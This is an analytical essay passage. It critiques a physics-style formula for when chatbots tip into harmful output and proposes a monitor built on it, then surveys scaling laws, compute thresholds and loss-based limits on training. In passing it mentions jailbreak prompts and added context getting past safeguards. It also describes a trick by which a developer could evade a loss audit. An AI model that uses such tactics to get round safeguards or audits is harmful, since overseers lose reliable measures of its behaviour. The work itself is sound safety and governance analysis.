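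However, the weights in the attention heads were close to the simple picture from the start. According to the paper's methods, each head received a copy of the same three-dimensional vectors, and its tables passed them on with only random noise added, which typically altered each number by about 5 per cent. The MLP's weights were random and fairly small. The simulation therefore shows that the mechanism survives slight disturbances, but not that it survives the changes a network learns in training, which can turn and stretch the vectors much more.

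Even in this simulation, individual parts had large effects. Adding only the skip connection, which adds each input vector to the attention head's output, moved the switch from step 4 to step 2. Rescaling then cancelled this effect. The final difference was one step partly because these two larger changes offset each other, and they may not do so in another network.

Better evidence comes from Pythia-12B, a real trained model. Johnson and Huo tracked x = C·(D − B), where C is now the average vector of the conversation and a positive x favours D. For three loaded questions, x grew to 327 to 405 times its early-layer value, compared with 25 times for the control question about France. These ratios overstate the effect because x starts close to zero and dot products also grow when vectors get longer. But the difference from the control suggests that the model builds up the contrast between the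 two answers as it processes the question. It is unclear whether this contrast causes the later output or just reflects the wording of the question.

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, give a more general derivation for any number of layers. They refer to the "massive over-simplifications" of the one-head model, which is now a special case. Suppose the conversation starts with A and every later output is B. After t layers, the final vector is a mixture of A and B, and the model switches when the share of A falls below

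B·(D − B) / [(A − B)·(B − D)].

For the vectors in the worked example, this critical share is 0.08/0.19, or 42 per cent. Each extra layer mixes more of the prompt back in, which delays the switch. The delay levels off after a few layers if each layer's attention stays narrow, but it can grow without limit if attention is spread evenly. A forecast from the one-head formula could therefore be far too early for a deep network.

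This derivation is more realistic about depth, but it still leaves out the MLPs, the rescaling and the learned tables. To show that attention alone is enough to cause repetition, Huo and Johnson removed the MLPs and then the rescaling from GPT-2, and it still fell into repeating itself. But removing those parts may have caused the repetition by damaging the trained network. As with the compressed-computation model, a stronger test would be to remove only the suspected cause, the competition between B and D, from an intact network and check whether the switching stops.

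On the fourth step, Johnson and Huo accept that safety training could move B and D far enough apart to keep B·D below B·B, so that the model never switches on that topic. They argue that a new topic or an attacker's prompt could bring the danger back. This warning is reasonable and fits long experience with jailbreaks. But it explains only how this could happen, because nobody has measured these vectors in a safety-trained chatbot before and after such an attack. The tests used GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, which all lack safety training.

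They also reply to the suggestion that D − B is just the refusal direction, which other researchers had found in models' internal space and linked to refusing harmful requests. In Pythia-12B, the cosine of the angle between the two was 0.04 for the question about France and between 0.38 and 0.65 for the loaded questions. The directions are clearly different, but they also overlap considerably, since two random directions in that model's 5,120 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.014.

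### "Compatible" evidence from commercial systems

The fifth step relies on studies by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In 2025 the group sent 60 high-risk prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times each and found harmful content in 53 per cent of the 1,200 responses. The rate was 44 per cent for self-harm and 66 per cent for eating disorders. Johnson and Huo could not inspect the model's vectors, so they compared four general patterns with the formula. Harm rates differed between topics, added context could get past the safeguards, responses got steadily worse once they turned harmful, and repeating the same prompt gave mixed results. They call these patterns "compatible" with the formula and argue that each follows from a separate part of it.

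The patterns fit the model, but it is hard to think of a theory of chatbots they would contradict. Any system that learned more about some topics than others and takes earlier messages into account would probably show the first three, and random sampling of words would produce the fourth. None of the patterns requires B·D to be larger than B·B.

Johnson and Huo also calculated the starting preference for D in Pythia-12B for eight prompts from the study. It was positive for all eight, and they compare this with the 1 in 256 chance of getting the same result from coin flips. But these were case studies of harmful responses, so always predicting harm would also have been right all eight times. The test should have included prompts that ChatGPT had answered safely.

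In a later study of ten chatbots and users planning violence, the share of harmful responses ranged from 31 per cent for Claude to 100 per cent for Perplexity. Johnson and Huo see this as the same competition reappearing in the products of ten companies. But if all these systems use similar attention, the large differences in how often they refuse must come from their training and safeguards. The formula includes these only through vectors that nobody outside the companies can measure.

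### What 207,443 turns of conversation can test

Stanford researchers collected the largest dataset, which consists of chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Johnson and Huo used 207,443 chatbot turns from 3,278 of these conversations to study what makes the next turn undesirable. They report odds ratios, where the odds are the probability of an undesirable turn divided by the probability of an acceptable one. For example, an odds ratio of 4.7 corresponds to a rise in probability from 10 to 34 per cent.

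| Predictor of an undesirable chatbot turn | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.73 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| User's previous turn was undesirable | 2.70 | 1.75 to 4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

They argue that only an account like theirs explains this order. If chatbots simply got worse in long conversations, length would matter. If only the latest message counted, the user's previous turn would be the best predictor. If conversations merely stuck to a topic, the first two ratios would be about equal.

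The last of these claims is doubtful. Suppose that half of all conversations are about a risky topic, where every turn has a 50 per cent chance of being undesirable, and the rest are about harmless topics, where the chance is 10 per cent. Earlier turns have no effect on later ones. A single undesirable turn is weak evidence about the topic, and the odds that the next turn is undesirable are about 2.4 times higher than after an acceptable turn. A long history makes the topic almost certain, and the odds then differ by a factor of 9 between risky and harmless topics. Length makes no difference. This model produces the same order as the table without any competition between vectors.

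One of Johnson and Huo's results counts against this exact model. When they shuffled the order of turns within each conversation, undesirable turns no longer clustered as they did in the real logs, so the risk can't have been constant throughout. But conversations move from one topic to another, and that alone would make such turns cluster. The clustering was also modest, with a correlation of 0.09 between successive turns. The data came from only 19 people, all of whom had been harmed, so the data can't show how well the pattern would separate harmful conversations from ordinary ones.

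The paper acknowledges that this regression tests whether undesirable content carries forward in a conversation, "rather than the residual-stream basin geometry directly". The predictors were labels that the Stanford researchers had given to messages, and the analysis used no vectors from inside a chatbot. The regression supports the practical advice to consider a conversation's whole history, which a developer could follow without accepting the spin model.

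Johnson and Huo describe the result as a prediction made 11 months before the data appeared, citing their April 2025 paper. That paper's main text gives a formula for the switch within one response, from which a reader can infer that undesirable content in the prompt makes the switch happen earlier. It does not state the ranking in the table. It also attributes the switch to attention spreading thinner as the text grows, so a reader might have expected length to matter.

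### The August experiment and an outside test

The best-designed experiment in the series is about repetition, not harm. In *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, Johnson, Huo and Li (2026) generated text with Llama-3.1-70B at 14 settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words. They used some of the runs to find a direction in the model's internal space that separated repetitive text from varied text, then tested it on 140 other runs. A run's average position along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.93 with how much it repeated itself. Among runs at the same temperature, the correlation was still 0.57.

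They also pushed the model along this direction while it was writing. At the highest temperature tested, the strongest push raised the share of repeated four-word sequences by 26 percentage points (confidence interval 10 to 43). This intervention is much better evidence of a cause than the earlier comparisons, and the separate test runs remove the risk of fitting the direction to the results.

It still doesn't confirm the tipping formula. Johnson and colleagues learned the direction from examples of repetition rather than calculating it from B and D. They also averaged the position over the same text in which they measured repetition, which recognizes repetition rather than forecasting it. All the runs used one fixed prompt, so the result may not apply to other prompts.

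Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, tested a related model that Huo and Johnson had proposed earlier to explain repetition and bias. They extracted the query and key tables from every attention head in GPT-2 and used them to predict which token should come next. When they suppressed the heads that best fitted the predictions, the output probabilities changed in the expected direction. This supports describing attention in terms of spins, and the test uses the learned tables that the tipping formula leaves out. But it concerns the next token in GPT-2, not when a model switches to harmful content.

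Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reported in October 2026 that another study by Johnson and Huo had appeared in the journal Patterns. No outside group seems to have tested the formula for n* itself on new questions or on a safety-trained chatbot. Such a test would be fairly easy for anyone with access to a model's internal vectors, since Johnson and Huo describe their method in detail.

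### A monitor worth trialling

Johnson and Huo propose using the formula as a monitor that runs alongside a model and raises an alarm when n* gets too small. They intend it for models that run offline on phones, where a company can't filter the output from its servers or quickly fix a fault. The monitor needs only a few dot products per token, far less computation than the model itself. A preference for B or D that is close to zero also signals that the monitor's forecast is unreliable.

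The idea is good enough to justify a trial. The trial should use the model the company wants to ship and conversations that were not used to choose the phrases, including safe ones, negated sentences and several languages. It should count misses and false alarms and measure how early the alarms come. In 13 of the 18 original cases the switch was immediate, so a monitor would have had at most one token's notice. That might still be enough to stop a response before the harmful sentence is complete.

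The most important comparison is with a linear probe, the simple classifier that outperformed sparse autoencoders in the Google DeepMind tests. The sign of C·(D − B) is in effect also a linear probe, but its weights come from 12 phrases instead of labelled examples. It might do better than a trained probe on topics that have no labelled examples yet. If a trained probe catches more harmful conversations with the same number of false alarms, a developer has no reason to prefer the spin model.

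Even a fairly accurate monitor may raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 turns harmful, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of these but also 10 per cent of the others. Then only about one alarm in 112 is real. By the cost-loss rule, this would be acceptable if an alarm triggers something minor, such as a second check by a small classifier on the phone, but hardly if it ends the conversation or notifies a parent.

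An n* that is infinite or longer than any response can't justify releasing a model or removing other safeguards. In the sentence check, the vectors missed none of the 16 cases with undesirable content, but a method that misses 17 per cent of such cases would have a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. To extend the result to all chatbots, Johnson and Huo would also have to meet the usual requirements for a universality claim. Above all, they would have to show that what networks learn in training doesn't affect the switch, but their own account of safety training implies that it does.

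Huo and Johnson also suggest that many AI failures are a "foreseeable engineering risk" rather than inherently unpredictable, which could matter when courts decide who is liable for harm. Testers have shown repeatedly that chatbots sometimes give dangerous advice, so companies can foresee that risk without a formula. The claim that a company could have foreseen the switch in a particular conversation is much stronger, and a court would need evidence from the chatbot involved.

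## Scaling laws and compute thresholds

Several safety rules have set thresholds for the computing power, or compute, used to train a model, partly because of scaling laws. These formulas predict a language model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, and developers trust them enough to plan very expensive training runs around them. But the formulas predict only loss, and regulators care about harm, so a compute threshold also assumes that lower loss brings new capabilities and that some of these are dangerous.

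### The Chinchilla formula

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 language models and fitted the losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters and similar training compute, because Gopher had seen too little text for its size.

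In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the formula fitted the data badly because the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations for Chinchilla. The table compares the two fits for Chinchilla and for larger models also trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

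| Training operations | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10²⁵ | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| 10²⁶ | 913 billion | 18.3 trillion | 1.80 | 1.88 |

The fits nearly agree for Chinchilla, but their predictions differ more as models grow. At 10²⁶ operations, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.80. The corrected formula has a minimum loss of 1.82, so if the correction is right, no model of any size can reach 1.80.

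Neither formula has a special point at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Multiplying N by ten divides the second term by about 2.2 whatever the starting value, so regulators need other evidence to choose a threshold.

### Where the power law might come from

In 2020, Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed a theory that derives the exponent from the geometry of the data. Suppose the inputs vary in d independent ways. A network with N parameters can divide this space into roughly N regions, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If it fits a straight-line approximation within each region, its error is proportional to the square of the width, so its squared error falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.34 implies that text has about 12 dimensions, but a 2020 scaling law without a floor had an exponent of 0.076, which implies about 53. The inferred dimension therefore depends heavily on how one fits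 the curve.

Another approach replaces the network with linear regression on random features that stay fixed during training. Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully solved such a model in 2022. A model with N features captures roughly the N directions along which the data varies most. If the variance along the i-th direction falls as i^(−1−a), the variance the model misses is proportional to N^(−a), so the loss follows a power law. But this result relies on an assumed power law in the data, and real networks learn their features.

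Superposition is another candidate explanation for scaling laws. Simon and colleagues consider predicting the exponents in advance the decisive test, and they report that no framework can yet do this robustly across realistic settings. The exponents may also depend on the network's design and training algorithm. For now, scaling laws resemble Boyle's law before anyone had a theory of molecules. Boyle's law works well for air at ordinary pressures but fails for a gas about to turn liquid, and Boyle would have needed a theory to predict where it would fail.

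### Thresholds in law and company policy

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers began in August 2026. In the Act's introductory text, compute is described as one relevant approximation of a model's capabilities, and the Commission is expected to adjust the threshold as technology changes. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below it, for example because of its benchmark results or its number of users.

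California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. President Biden used the same threshold in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. An expert report that preceded SB 53 favoured compute among the available measures of cost, but advised combining it with other criteria.

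Both laws rely on the rough observation that models trained with more compute have usually been more capable, and neither contains a scaling formula. Both also count the compute used in later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes. The Chinchilla formula does not cover that stage.

Anthropic's earlier policies relied on scaling laws much more directly. They measured training in effective compute, which counts a better training method as extra compute, so doubling both the compute and the method's efficiency is a fourfold increase. The 2023 policy required new tests at every fourfold increase. It also required a safety buffer, so that the tests would trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Since six is more than four, a model could not become dangerous between two tests,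 provided that Anthropic had estimated the buffer correctly. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to rely on regular risk reports instead of the fourfold trigger.

### From compute to loss

Within a single family of models, compute predicts loss very reliably. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable over time because training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a loss that takes 10²⁵ operations to reach today would take about an eighth as many in two years. The threshold would then miss models as good as those it was meant to cover.

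Effective compute is supposed to correct for this, but it may not have a single value. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large models more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by four in a run of 10²⁵. If a fourfold increase in effective compute triggered new tests, a developer who measured the gain on small models would wrongly conclude that the large model didn't need them.

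### From loss to capability

Two models can have the same loss but very different abilities. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two had about the same loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes the difference largely to reinforcement learning.

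Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much models improve without progress in pretraining. He fitted the scores of 19 openly available reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, as a function of pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace (35 to 75 per cent) would have continued without any progress in pretraining. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.90, and hardly depended on whether he measured the loss on code or on web text. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not carry over to the leading closed models, particularly if a cap on loss pushed companies to put more effort into improving models in other ways.

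DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. This took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. After further training with reinforcement learning, R1, released in January 2025, matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding benchmarks.

### Do abilities emerge suddenly?

Even when a lower loss brings new abilities, they may appear suddenly. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. In their examples, such as multi-digit arithmetic, performance stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose steeply.

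Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric can create the jump. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. If the error rate per token halves with each tenfold increase in compute, the two measures look very different:

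| Compute, relative to the first model | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% |
| 100 | 90% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 60% |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option highest. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jumps in its scores became smooth curves. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

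This explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on several benchmarks, models of different sizes performed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The pattern persisted with smoother metrics. If that is right, loss predicts the onset of an ability better than size does. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training data and tokenizer, much as a critical temperature applies only to one substance.

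For safety, the harsh metric is often the right one. A program that breaks into a computer has to work as a whole, and one with 95 per cent of its tokens right will usually fail. The reply from Schaeffer and colleagues is still useful, because partial credit can give earlier warning. In the table, a developer who counted only complete answers would see almost no success in the first model, while the token score would already show steady progress. OpenAI did something similar when it predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. But such a forecast is possible only if someone has thought of the task first. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which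 loss.

How dangerous a model's capabilities are depends on factors that no scaling law includes. A model that can help design a pathogen is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if a company can filter its answers. A specialized model may also need far less compute to be dangerous, which is why Biden's order set a threshold of only 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

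### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed the measure as a common basis for safety standards. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token.

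*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Pachocki, as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". OpenAI would have needed more than three years to get from 0.76 to 0.69 at the old rate, but needs less than six months at the new one.

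The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now estimates it at four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The sample of code is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

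If compute grows by the same factor every year, a scaling law alone predicts that the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage each year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. Something else must have caused the acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once.

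A rough calculation supports this. When size and data grow together, the original Chinchilla exponents imply that the loss above the floor falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.5 and the company had quadrupled its training compute every year after GPT-4, the loss should have fallen by nearly 0.08 in the first year. The old trend was much slower than that, and the new one is about twice as fast. If OpenAI is partly catching up, the new rate may not last, and neither rate is a good basis for predicting when a model will reach a given loss.

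Capability scores and pretraining loss improved fastest at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places an acceleration in scores around the rise of reasoning models, which began in 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat. In 2026 the loss fell quickly, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a matching change in trend. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, and that progress in this skill raises benchmark scores without changing the loss.

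### What the new trend does to old thresholds

How well a legal compute threshold still works depends on why the loss fell. If OpenAI mainly used more compute, its models crossed 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations sooner and the laws still covered them. If it mainly used compute more efficiently, a model just below a threshold can now be much stronger than the people who set the threshold expected. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute.

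With a test every six months, the loss now falls by about 0.078 between tests, compared with about 0.011 on the old trend. A fixed schedule that was cautious in 2024 may therefore leave a large change untested. Scheduling tests by effective compute handles this better in principle, because faster progress brings the next test forward.

Converting a fall in loss into effective compute requires knowing the loss floor. With the exponent of 0.15, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 implies a 7-fold increase in effective compute if the floor is 0.3, a 21-fold increase if it is 0.5, and an 82-fold increase if it is 0.6. Under Anthropic's old rule, these increases would amount to one, two and three fourfold steps, respectively. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the difficulties of his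 own proposal.

### Limiting loss instead of compute

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and don't cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Developers would then measure loss directly instead of predicting it from compute, which is uncertain. They would still have to agree on how to measure it. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If one model splits the same text into 30 per cent more tokens than another and predicts it equally well, its loss per token would be 0.70 when the other's is 0.91. Measuring loss per character would easily correct this.

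Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns zero probability to any text containing the letter Z, so its loss on that text is infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep improving their methods under a cap and then advance quickly once it was lifted. They still support the proposal, because a temporary delay is worth something and the signatories could tighten a flawed standard.

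Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic and published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan, who helped discover scaling laws, considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he stresses that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning further, although reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems. If Ivanov's estimate applies to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. That slowdown may well be worthwhile, but it would not keep a capped model from becoming dangerous.

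### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the best defence of compute thresholds in 2024. They argue that regulators should use compute to pick out models that deserve closer examination, but shouldn't rely on it alone to decide which safeguards a developer needs. They don't claim that compute measures risk. For this purpose, compute has practical advantages over loss and capability tests, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check the estimate against the number of processors and the length of the run.

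A threshold of 10²⁶ operations also spares small companies. A processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second needs about 70 million hours to reach it, which costs about $140 million at $2 an hour. A developer who can afford this can also afford some tests and a published safety plan, so including a harmless model by mistake does little damage.

Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and the critics have a point about this risk. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Lowering the threshold helps only for a while and captures many more harmless models. The European approach is better because the Commission can also designate a model for reasons other than compute.

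SB 53 gives California's authorities no such power over individual models, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027. The department could recommend adding models that reach a certain loss, or a certain score on dangerous-capability tests, whatever their compute. Under the current definition, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the law, and its developer would need evidence from the model itself to claim that it is safe.
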